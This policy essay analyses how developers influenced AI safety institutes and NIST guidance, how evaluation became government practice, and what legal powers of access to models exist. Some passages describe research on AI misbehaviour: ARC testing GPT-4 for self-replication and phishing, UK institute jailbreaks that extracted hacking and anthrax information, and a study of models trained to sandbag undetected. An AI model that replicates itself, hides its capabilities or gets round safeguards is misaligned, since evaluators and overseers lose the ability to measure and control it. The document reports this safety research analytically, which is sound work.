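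In early 2024, researchers interviewed 17 sets of experts on AI policy, none of them then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, the experts named agenda-setting as a way industry exerts influence. Formal advocacy, such as lobbying and written comments, came up in 13. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured by industry, though many were worried about the level of influence. Public comments are therefore only part of the evidence a researcher would need to assess that influence.

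Marginal risk is the change that looks most like a success for developers, because the Forum requested clarity and NIST wrote the term into the scope of the guidance. But the July draft had already told developers to compare a model with the other tools available to an attacker. NTIA, which is in the same department as NIST, had used the term in its own report on open models that summer, and the Forum quoted that definition to NIST. The two agencies had good reason to use the same language whether or not a company asked. TechFreedom and the AI Alliance were also pressing for it.

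We can't tell whether the Forum's letter made any difference without knowing whether officials had planned the change before September 2024 or had resisted it until the comments arrived.

It is also debatable whether the change was bad for the public. Measuring marginal risk usually makes sense, because a model that repeats what is in a library book adds little danger. The difficulty is the baseline, since in January NIST told developers to account for tools that attackers already have, including "existing models". If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points over the previous one, the chance rises by twenty points after ten releases, though no company ever reports an increase of more than two. Measuring every model against the tools that existed before any of them would avoid this. A developer would usually prefer the moving baseline, but NIST could have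 chosen it simply because attackers do have the older models.

The change to risk limits, by contrast, helped developers even though their trade body had not asked for it. In July NIST wanted companies to set a risk limit for each threat and compare their estimates with it. For example, a developer might have set a limit of a one-in-a-million chance per year that its model would enable a nerve-agent attack. In January NIST instead asked developers to list the capabilities they expected a model to have and choose safeguards to match. Developers now have to explain why their safeguards are adequate, but they no longer have to commit beforehand to a level of risk that would stop a release.

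The documented objection to the limits came from Schuett and colleagues, though comparing only the two drafts might suggest that industry had lobbied the limits away. They argued that estimates of the probability of harm were still too unreliable for deciding whether a company should release a model. They recommended limits based on capabilities, which evaluators can test more reliably. Under their proposal, a company would release a model only if the model lacked the dangerous capability or had adequate safeguards. NIST adopted the focus on capabilities but not the fixed rule.

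The idea still had links to industry. The researchers pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already using capability limits. Schuett had once worked in Google DeepMind's public policy team, and he sat on a task force within the US consortium's working group on safety and security. So a practice that companies had developed may have reached NIST through a non-profit, with no company asking for it. That would fit the explanation that public and private researchers share the same ideas, but also what Wei and colleagues call cultural capture, in which shared backgrounds and relationships make officials more receptive to industry's views. The drafts aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, or to rule out a private request.

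Someone with the full set of comments could check whether any company objected to the risk limits and whether anyone asked NIST to remove the word "canceled". NIST warned commenters that their comments could be released under the Freedom of Information Act.

### What became of the guidance

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidance five days after NIST released the January draft. NIST took comments on the draft until 15 March 2025, and in June the Commerce Secretary renamed the institute and gave it new instructions. A year after comments closed, NIST's website still presented the draft as the latest version.

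Developers probably had not asked for the guidance to be left unfinished. The Forum had hoped for a final report that would make safety practices more consistent across the industry. A company worried about the guidance might still have been glad to see it stall, but the new administration was discarding much of its predecessor's AI policy, which is enough to explain the outcome.

### The AI Action Plan

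Developers disagreed more openly in March 2025, when they sent the White House their proposals for the AI Action Plan. Anthropic wanted the government to test American and foreign models better for national-security risks. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would relieve companies of state AI laws, and Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic called for tighter controls on chip exports, while Google complained that the existing rules could harm American competitiveness.

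The July plan gave the US institute a lead role in national-security testing, which was close to Anthropic's request and compatible with OpenAI's. But the security agencies had their own reasons to want such tests, and the institute had been running them since 2024. The plan did not override state laws, though it discouraged federal agencies from funding AI projects in states with burdensome rules. It also directed the institute to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, which is easier to explain by the administration's rivalry with China than by anything the developers needed.

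The UK institute published its research agenda in 2025, apparently without first releasing a draft for comment. Without a draft or comments to compare it with, outsiders can see what the institute chose to study but not what it changed or who asked for the changes.

### Agent security in 2026

NIST asked for advice again in early 2026, this time on how to secure AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, reviewed the responses. Google wanted NIST to develop tests designed for agents. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that the definitions of a security incident in the federal information security law and NIST's incident response guide do not fit an agent that causes harm while using access its owner has given it.

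Researchers at Princeton called for ways to measure how reliable agents are, arguing that critical infrastructure needs systems that work at least 99.9% of the time. The defence company Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, each proposed a shared catalogue of AI vulnerabilities like the existing one for ordinary software.

The October practices on AI agent incidents addressed the general subject that Anthropic and Microsoft had raised, but they covered agents that escape their operators' controls. The two companies had described an agent that does damage with permissions it was meant to have. Matching requests to results by topic would make this look like a success for both companies, although neither had asked for guidance on escapes in that part of its filing.

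## Did the institutes take up evaluation because developers preferred it?

Both governments had chosen to focus on evaluation by November 2023, before developers commented on NIST's drafts, so those comments cannot explain why the institutes concentrate on it. The idea had reached the governments over the previous eight months through documents by safety researchers, company employees and officials. Developers encouraged it but did not invent it, and many of the researchers who promoted it wanted governments to go further than voluntary testing.

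### How the idea reached government

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Californian non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, did much of the early testing for dangerous abilities. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became a separate organisation, METR. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team tested whether the model could keep itself running without human help by copying itself to new computers and acquiring money or other resources.

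The researchers let GPT-4 run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. They then tested it on parts of the problem, such as phishing a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server or hiring someone through the odd-job site TaskRabbit. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reported that the model had been ineffective at replicating itself and that ARC had not tested the final version.

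OpenAI had little commercial reason to want this test. Customers weren't asking whether GPT-4 could escape to another server, and a positive result would have badly damaged the company. Christiano worried that people might lose control of AI systems. But he and Beth Barnes, who led the tests, had both worked at OpenAI, and they could test only the models that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to show them.

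In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. More than half of them worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The others included Christiano, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at universities and policy non-profits. The paper recommended dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what harm a model could do, and alignment evaluations, which measure whether it tends to do that harm. Its list of dangerous capabilities included cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons and "self-proliferation", which was close to what ARC had tested.

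Shevlane and his co-authors also suggested that governments require outside audits of the most capable models and make clear in regulation that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks. So the best-known early argument for evaluation, written mostly by developers' employees, included a structural constraint.

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments it had agreed with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, a model's capacity to "self-replicate" and social harms such as bias. They did not promise to hold back a model that did badly in these tests. They meant the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same ground.

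White House staff reused most of the list in President Biden's executive order of 30 October. The order commissioned guidance from NIST on red-teaming and on evaluating harmful capabilities. It also directed the Commerce Department to require reports, including red-team results, from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Until NIST's guidance was ready, those results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Reporting tests would no longer be voluntary, but the order gave nobody the power to stop a release.

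NIST's consortium notice, published three days after the order, reused the order's wording on harmful capabilities. Two of the consortium's five working groups covered capability evaluation and red-teaming.

| Document (2023) | Who wrote it | What carried over | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test results, March | OpenAI, reporting ARC's tests | Starting point: self-replication | Nothing |
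| *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, May | 21 researchers, more than half at developers | Self-replication, now beside cyberattacks and weapons | Nothing, though they proposed compulsory audits and limits on deployment |
| White House commitments, July | Officials and seven companies | Outside testing for weapons, cyber and self-replication risks | Nothing enforceable |
| Executive order, October | White House staff | The same three risks, plus red-teaming | Reports on the largest models |
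| Consortium notice, November | NIST | Evaluation of harmful capabilities, and red-teaming | Nothing |

The list of dangers barely changed from March to October, but the proposal to keep dangerous models off the market had disappeared by July. If developers' preferences changed the programme, this is most likely where they did. The published texts don't show whether a company asked for the omission, and the law could also explain it. Biden could demand information from companies under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national security, but a licensing system would almost certainly have needed an act of Congress.

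Britain took a more direct route. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce, the predecessor of the UK AI Safety Institute, announced that it was working with ARC Evals and that Christiano and Bengio had joined its advisory board. The institute later wrote that there had been "no playbook" for such a body. Its first published results came from an April 2024 exercise that covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, according to the institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). All of these subjects except safeguards, meaning how well a model's protections hold, were on the 2023 lists.

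Two of Shevlane's co-authors later took senior jobs at the institutes. Jade Leung joined the British one, and Christiano became head of AI safety at the American one. Both had worked on evaluation before they joined government, as we would expect if researchers brought the idea with them.

Japan is only a limited test of this. It set up an institute centred on evaluation without having a developer of OpenAI's rank, but its choice was not independent. Burges Salmon, a law firm summarising a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says the British process leading up to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced the Japanese and American institutes as well as Britain's own. Japan may have copied an existing model.

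### What developers said they wanted in 2023

Developers favoured public money for evaluation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that OpenAI, responding to a request for comment in 2023, called risk and capability evaluation "nascent" and suggested that the government help it mature. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that funding measurement research was important. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) quotes his testimony as an example of how companies argue for delaying regulation.

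The quotation is accurate, but Amodei asked for more than research money in the same testimony. He also wanted new models to have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders. Two months earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked senators for an agency that would license the most capable models. At least in public, neither man proposed voluntary testing as a substitute for rules.

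Developers' private preferences may have differed from their public ones. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation are often much less supportive in private. A developer could also ask for licensing knowing that Congress was unlikely to pass it, and so get credit for the request while the programme stayed voluntary in practice.

Both statements came after ARC had tested GPT-4 and Britain had set up its taskforce, so neither can have been the source of the idea. Developers probably had more effect by making evaluation easy to start. Sunak could get promises of access at a meeting, whereas a licensing law would have taken a year or more and a fight in Parliament. A minister in a hurry would have started with testing even if he also wanted licences.

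### The case against evaluation

Someone can accept that safety researchers developed the tests and still object that governments let companies benefit from good results without requiring them to act on bad ones. If an institute finds that a new model would help an amateur make a nerve agent, it tells the company, which can fix the problem, release the model anyway or stop inviting the institute to test its models. If the institute finds nothing, the company can mention the government's test when it launches the product.

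The government has put off licensing, limits on computing power, pauses and liability because it is waiting for better tests. Officials also get used to treating test results as the evidence that counts. Someone who wants to limit AI because it concentrates power in a few companies then has no such evidence to offer, because no test of a model measures concentration of power.

No single critic makes the whole of this argument, and the critics want different things.

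The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) is mainly about the missing legal powers. The institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, drew on conversations with dozens of people working on evaluation in companies, universities and civil society. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that its researchers also reviewed the literature. They identified three weaknesses:

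- A developer can train a model on the test questions, or choose the tests it expects to pass.
- A small change to a model after the test can alter its behaviour and override its safety features, so the tested version may say little about the one that the public uses.
- Safety depends on where and how people use a product. Testing GPT-4 in a laboratory reveals little about a particular app built on it.

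Many of the evaluators interviewed thought existing tests suited companies better than the public or regulators, because companies prioritise performance and failures that would embarrass them. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". It compared the voluntary system to one in which drug companies set the standards for their own medicines and no regulator can refuse approval.

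It proposed more testing, backed by legal powers. It wanted the UK institute to work with sector regulators and to have the power to demand models and training data and to block releases. It estimated that effective safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and said industry might have to pay through fees or levies. It also proposed certification schemes to support independent evaluators, according to UKAuthority. By August 2025 it was also asking who would decide what "safe AI" means under any British law, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

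The word "only" in its conclusion goes too far, because OpenAI and Anthropic improved their security after the institutes found flaws. But the companies could fix those flaws and still sell their products. A voluntary system is much less likely to work when a company should not sell its product at all.

Abdu and Jacobs, of the University of Michigan, are more concerned with legitimacy. They argue that evaluations in AI are taking the place of technical standards like those for medical devices or food safety. Standards bodies usually consult manufacturers, users and regulators until there is some agreement about what a product should do, and evaluators then test whether it does. In AI the tests have come first. Anyone can publish a benchmark without wider agreement on what counts as safe, and a company can pick the benchmarks that suit it.

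Some critics think that writing evaluations gives companies an authority they haven't earned. A developer that writes a test for election misinformation starts to look like an expert on elections. A public argument about whose harms matter becomes a technical question, and the people best placed to answer such questions mostly work for developers.

This criticism applies better to companies' own benchmarks than to NIST's guidance. NIST revised its misuse guidance after public comments, which is fairly close to the procedure Abdu and Jacobs want. The criticism also applies better to the institutes' individual tests of new models, because outsiders have no say in what those tests cover. Abdu and Jacobs also write that "governance by evaluation is not the problem". They want governments to agree on standards before choosing tests, and to involve the people affected and experts in the relevant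 harms. They warn, though, that companies can dominate standards bodies too.

Yew and Judge, researchers at Brown University and the University of California, Berkeley, apply a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu to AI evaluations. Wu, who studied how file-sharing services responded to copyright law, distinguished technology that helps a company avoid an existing law from technology that helps it get a more favourable one. Yew and Judge argue that evaluations can help companies get more favourable laws by leading governments to rely on voluntary promises, typically that a company will add certain safeguards if its model reaches a certain capability.

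They describe a circular argument in which companies present evaluation as rigorous enough for the public to trust their voluntary promises but too immature to support a law. Amodei made the second claim in 2024, when he wrote that evaluation's nascency "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments then pay for research to mature the science, which makes the promises look more credible, and legislation waits. Yew and Judge add that the institutes risk becoming a means of reassuring the public about a privately run system. They compare evaluators with the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the banks whose bonds they rated.

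Waiting for better tests before legislating is a real problem, because the science is never finished. Governments could avoid it by deciding in advance how good the tests must be before legislation follows, or by passing a law whose details officials can update. Yew and Judge show that evaluation can be useful to a company that wants to avoid binding rules. They do not show that this is why the institutes adopted it, nor do they claim that evaluations are ineffective or that companies are insincere about them.

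Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think that evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that a test matters only if a law requires a company to act on the result, and that evaluators should have been campaigning for that law. They also object that evaluation reverses the burden of proof, because the public now has to show that each model is dangerous. In their view, if experts disagree about whether a technology could cause human extinction, its developers should have to show that it is safe. They add that evaluators who need access to models, and who often come from the companies or later join them, cannot criticise developers freely.

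This is the most direct challenge to the institutes, because Irving has acknowledged that their tests cannot rule out every risk. A test showing that a model can't yet do something may also leave a minister less worried than he should be. But the alternative depends on persuading governments to accept the reversed burden of proof, and none of the three first-wave institutes began with the power to impose it.

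### What defenders of evaluation reply

The institutes' defenders answer that companies would still make release decisions if the institutes closed, and that officials would have no way to check the companies' claims. The institutes never had the power to block a model, which excuses them but not the ministers who decided what powers to ask Parliament or Congress for.

The charge that testing sets aside structural constraints is harder to settle. Many people who promoted evaluation also wanted such constraints. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Jade Leung and colleagues, discussed licensing and enforcement powers alongside tests before release. Leung later helped build an institute without those powers, but she had not treated testing as a replacement for them.

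Defenders also argue that limits need measurements. If a law forbade the release of any model that substantially helps a novice make a biological weapon, somebody would have to define "substantially" and measure the help. A government that already employs people who can do this can write and enforce the law sooner. American drug regulation developed in similar stages. The Food and Drug Administration had decades of experience before Congress required companies in 1962 to prove that their medicines worked. But Congress acted after the thalidomide disaster, so a body of skilled testers may still not get real powers until there is a catastrophe.

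The argument is stronger for some limits than for others. Officials can enforce a cap on computing power by counting operations, without testing what a model can do, and a pause can start on a fixed date. Testing still helps a government decide whether the cap should be 10²⁶ operations or a hundred times more, and a court deciding a liability case would want to know whether a company's own tests had warned it of the danger. But none of these governments needed a mature science of evaluation to start on those laws, so its immaturity would have been a weak reason to delay a cap or a liability rule.

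It is also unclear how much work on limits the testers displaced. An engineer who writes cyberattack tests probably wouldn't otherwise be drafting liability law. Ministers' attention is scarcer, though, and a minister who can point to a well-funded institute may feel less pressure to legislate. Britain's widely admired institute and lack of binding law on the most powerful models fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that ministers wanted investment from AI companies and would have delayed the law anyway.

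Defenders can point out that government tests sometimes produce evidence that a company would rather not publicise, as the UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra did. Campaigners for binding rules can use this evidence, but it will be about weapons, hacking or loss of control, because those are the dangers that the 2023 documents listed. The July commitments also included bias and discrimination, and the executive order contained separate work on civil rights, but neither became central to the tests that the UK institute published in 2024. People who care most about those harms therefore have a better case against the institutes' choice of what to measure than against measurement itself.

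The institutes respond to the concern about public credit by saying that they don't certify anything. Kore and Dhawan note that the UK institute does not designate any system as safe, but a customer who hears that the government tested a chatbot is unlikely to know that. Yew and Judge point out that the UK institute often doesn't publish its results or say whether a company acted on them. The institutes could reduce the problem by publishing at least a summary whenever a company advertises one of their tests.

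### What studies of regulatory capture measure

Two studies often support the claim that industry has captured AI policy, but neither tests whether industry chose the institutes' work.

Wei and colleagues held their interviews online in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics or researchers and ten with people in American, European or British civil society. The first author showed each interviewee a table of ways that industry can influence policy, asked for additions and then asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts separately, and the other two settled disagreements.

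After agenda-setting and advocacy, interviewees most often raised influence over universities through funding, which came up in ten interviews. Control of information, such as withholding details about a model, came up in nine, and the social or technical prestige of company leaders and influence over the media came up in seven each. These figures count interviews in which an expert considered a mechanism important, so they don't measure how often companies used it or whether it worked. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to name what is on it.

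One expert thought that companies' announcements of voluntary policies effectively set the agenda for regulation. Another said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have more data than anyone else and their critics tend to lose. This supports the concern that a focus on testing favours developers. Most interviewees who worried about capture feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors.

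The study contains no finding about the institutes. The interviews took place within four months of the first two institutes being announced, and the US consortium launched during the interviews. When the researchers asked about undesirable policy outcomes, no interviewee suggested that companies were trying to capture policy through the structure of government bodies. That is mild evidence against the idea that developers designed the institutes, but most of the experts were American and would have had little evidence to judge by. The researchers' definition of capture also requires that a policy go against the public interest, which is hard to judge because the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

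*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news reports instead of interviews. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months to compare articles and academic work on corporate influence, and listed 27 mechanisms in five groups, ranging from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

The researchers drew 25 articles at random from a set they had collected and shared among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. To choose these, the researchers narrowed 24,629 search results to 683 Reuters articles with relevant words in their headlines, picked 181 by title and sampled 75. Two people read each article separately, then agreed on the final labels.

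They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms. Eleven articles, all from Reuters, contained none. Apart from public messaging, the most frequent mechanisms were ignoring existing laws and interpreting them contentiously, on subjects such as privacy, copyright and competition. Nearly half the articles contained a narrative justifying capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

The figure of 249 counts descriptions in news stories, so two stories about the same lawsuit can add two instances, and an influence that no journalist noticed adds none. The count also depends heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves and in 3% of those from Reuters. Before they discussed their labels, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Discussion is a reasonable way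 to resolve such differences, but the low initial agreement shows that the labels involve a lot of judgement. Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

Their method was also poorly suited to finding influence over the institutes. The headline filter included "summit", "policy" and the names of several companies, but not "institute", "testing" or "evaluation". If Reuters had reported that British officials had tested a new Claude model, the filter might well have discarded the story. None of the 27 mechanisms concerns a preference for evaluation over limits. The closest is "standard setting in consortia", which Birhane and colleagues define as consortia dictating practices without other relevant stakeholders. That definition doesn't fit the US consortium very well, because its members included universities and civil-rights groups.

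To test the claim, researchers would need to compare 2023 proposals for the institutes' work with what each government adopted, and to examine the drafts and correspondence behind the July commitments. In particular, they would try to establish when officials dropped compulsory audits and limits on deployment, and who had objected to them.

Concern about capture can also lead people away from licensing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because companies know so much more than officials that a regulator finds it hard not to defer to them, even when nobody is corrupt. If so, a licensing agency that couldn't test models itself would probably defer to developers more than the present institutes do. Wei and colleagues accordingly recommend more technical expertise in government, and suggest that full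 funding for NIST would reduce its reliance on industry.

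## Can governments study frontier AI without developers' cooperation?

Governments can study a good deal of AI without developers' help. They can download open-weight models and examine their internals, and they can buy subscriptions to closed ones. But they can't examine the internals of a closed model, or test one before release, unless the developer agrees or a law requires it. Governments need good relations with developers to get this access only if the law can't secure it, though supporters of close cooperation tend to conclude that good relations are essential.

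### The argument for close cooperation

No official seems to have set out the whole argument in one place, but officials, MPs and institute staff have between them stated most of it:

1. Private companies own the most capable models. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British jurisdiction.
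2. Testing a model through a public interface misses some risks. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that some experiments were possible only inside the companies.
3. Governments lack the computing power and staff to build equivalent models. On staff, Irving, in *Why I joined AISI*, wrote that every part of AI safety was short of people and that technical work close to policy was shorter still. On the technology, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan has acknowledged that Britain relies on someone else's.
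4. Forcing companies to disclose things would be slow and would bring less help than asking. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, came closest to this in a letter to MPs in September 2026. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him crediting "trusted relationships" for the institute's ability to test the most significant new models.

The conclusion is that governments should protect developers' goodwill and rely on voluntary access.

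The claims about ownership and staffing are hard to dispute. The UK institute pays at most £145,000 a year, except to its senior leaders, and The Star reports that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The claim about public interfaces holds for only some research questions. The claim about compulsion has the least support. De Zoete's letter shows that trust can bring access, but it doesn't show that a law would bring less. In the same letter, he acknowledged that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model.

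### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people often group together as "access": what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. The table covers the first two.

| Access | What evaluators can do | A question they can answer | What they still can't tell |
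|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the product as a customer does | Can an ordinary user get round the safeguards? | What the model could do without the safeguards |
| Interface with safeguards reduced | Question a model that rarely refuses, with filters off | How much could the model help a hacker? | Whether the model is underperforming on purpose |
| Internal reasoning and activations | Read the model's written reasoning and the signals inside it as it runs | Does the model behave differently when it recognises a test? | What further training would bring out |
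| Weights | Retrain or alter the model | How easily could a thief strip out the safeguards? | Why the model learned what it did |
| Training information | Inspect the data and methods | Had the model already seen the test questions? | How people will use the finished product |

Evaluators can do some useful work with public access alone. A UK institute team led by Xander Davies took about six hours to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and get hacking tips from it. In another exercise, his colleagues used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated questions until it explained how to make anthrax. A determined criminal could try either method. But Charnock and colleagues point out that usage limits on commercial products can stop evaluators from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result, and before a release there is no public product to test.

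Reduced safeguards matter most for long tasks, where a single refusal can end the test. In spring 2026 the UK institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours.

An interface also leaves the model on the company's computers, where its staff could watch the tests. In 2023 some researchers worried that a company might use what it saw to adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. TIME reports that the British government and the developers reached a compromise in which the companies would not log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers would keep classified information out of the models. The testers asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones, reasoning that a model able to give detailed advice on the first could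 do the same for the second. This reasoning is sound for general laboratory skills but probably weaker for a weapon that depends on one particular secret step.

Reading a model's chain of thought helps evaluators tell a real limit from a refusal or a poor effort, but it may fail if the model is trying to look weak. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK institute and elsewhere trained some models to underperform deliberately, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed against models that closely imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined the models' internal workings were more promising. Further training was best at bringing out the hidden ability, but evaluators can't retrain a model through an ordinary chat interface.

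Developers can give evaluators access to a model's weights without handing them over. They refused Britain's request in 2023 partly because of the risk of theft and partly because other governments, democratic or not, might then ask for the same. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run whatever analysis they like on a model without copying its weights. This would meet most of the scientific need and answer much of the security objection. Some risk remains, since evaluators can work out details such as a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to words. Charnock and colleagues also write that the tools for running such analyses privately are still too inefficient for reliable use at scale.

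Institutes know least about how models are trained. According to The Star, the UK institute's researchers receive no information about companies' training methods for the leading models. So they may be unable to check whether a model was trained on a published test.

The length of access can matter as much as its depth. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, while some other outside assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. A week leaves even less time to study what people can do with a model's help than the American thirty-day limit does.

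Research on structural constraints needs far less cooperation from developers. Someone working out how to verify a cap on computing power would want help from chip makers and data-centre operators more than from model developers. A legal scholar can study liability from statutes and court records. The argument for cooperation therefore applies mostly to evaluation, and an institute that concentrates on evaluation depends on developers mostly because it chose that subject.

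### Needing access and needing permission

Tax inspectors need to see a company's accounts, and the law entitles them to do so whether or not the company cooperates. Similarly, the first three premises show only that a government needs something from developers. Whether developers should be free to refuse depends entirely on the claim that compulsion is slow and unhelpful.

Passing a law is slow, as Britain's unfulfilled promise of binding rules shows. That is a good reason to use voluntary access in the meantime, but not to rely on it permanently. Developers were also slow to give voluntary access after the Bletchley summit.

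The concern that companies would withhold help is more serious, because a law cannot easily compel willing help. A company under a legal order can comply by supplying only what the order specifies. For example, it might provide an interface but no advice on which tools and instructions make the model perform best. The evaluators might then find that the model fails at a cyberattack that the company's own engineers could quickly get it to complete.

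But a friendly company can hold back the same advice without anyone knowing. A company that faces a compulsory test also has a selfish reason to help, because poorly informed evaluators can overestimate a danger as well as miss one, and a regulator might act on the mistake. And not every developer would treat a law as hostile. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation with testing, auditing and independent evaluators in a November 2026 essay. We can't infer from this how he would respond to a demand for Claude's weights.

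Voluntary cooperation also lets the company decide how to respond to test results. In October 2026, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs what they would do if the UK institute or the intelligence services warned them about a model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company could halt training or deployment, and Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith said his company would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing. Both added that they don't always control a model once another company hosts it. These promises are useful, but the developer would still judge whether the evidence was convincing.

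A House of Commons select committee listed the lack of statutory powers of access among ten gaps in British safeguards. It wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks and prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The separation might let the institute's scientists stay on good terms with developers while the regulator issues orders, but developers would still wonder whether what they told the scientists would reach the regulator. Ministers had not accepted the proposal by the end of November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

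US policy can limit Britain's power to compel access to frontier models, whether or not developers are willing to cooperate. In June 2026 the US government imposed temporary export restrictions that essentially barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from British testers, a senior official called this standing policy for every new frontier model, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

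The Ada Lovelace Institute has suggested making access a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. That might persuade a reluctant company, but it would not allow Anthropic to break an American export order. If Britain enforced the condition in that case, it would lose the product as well as the test. In July 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, warned that Britain could lose access to critical technology "at the whim of its partners". The United States, whose law does bind these developers, has chosen voluntary agreements.

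### Legal powers in Europe, America and Australia

The European Union has the strongest power in force to study models without developers' cooperation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a company for documents. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

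This covers American and Chinese models as long as their developers offer them in Europe. It is less clear what the Commission could do about a model that a developer keeps for its own staff or releases only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. There seems to be no public record yet of the Commission compelling an evaluation or fining a developer under these rules. It has had the power for only four months, so the lack of cases is little evidence of whether the Commission will use it.

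The depth of access is also unsettled. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code does not define in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest a level of access for each of three standards the code mentions. Ordinary questioning with minimal information would meet "best practice", partial access to a model's internals would meet "the state of the art", and full access with comprehensive information would count as "more innovative". A developer could instead interpret "appropriate" as three days of access to an interface. The Commission's first disputed case will probably clarify the requirement more than the code's text does.

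Illinois will require developers to undergo audits starting in 2028, so the requirement has not been used yet. An audit can reveal things that testing a finished model cannot, such as whether a company followed its own safety procedures during training. But a public institute benefits only if it receives the auditor's findings.

A law requiring developers to hire auditors can also recreate the dependence on developers that it was meant to end. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the companies would keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes him and describes the recommendations that a panel of experts made to California's governor the following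 month. The panel wants the state to license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lose their independence, and consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. Assignment is the more important idea, because auditors have much less reason to soften their findings if they will get the next job whatever the company thinks of the last report. Legislators had not yet voted on these recommendations.

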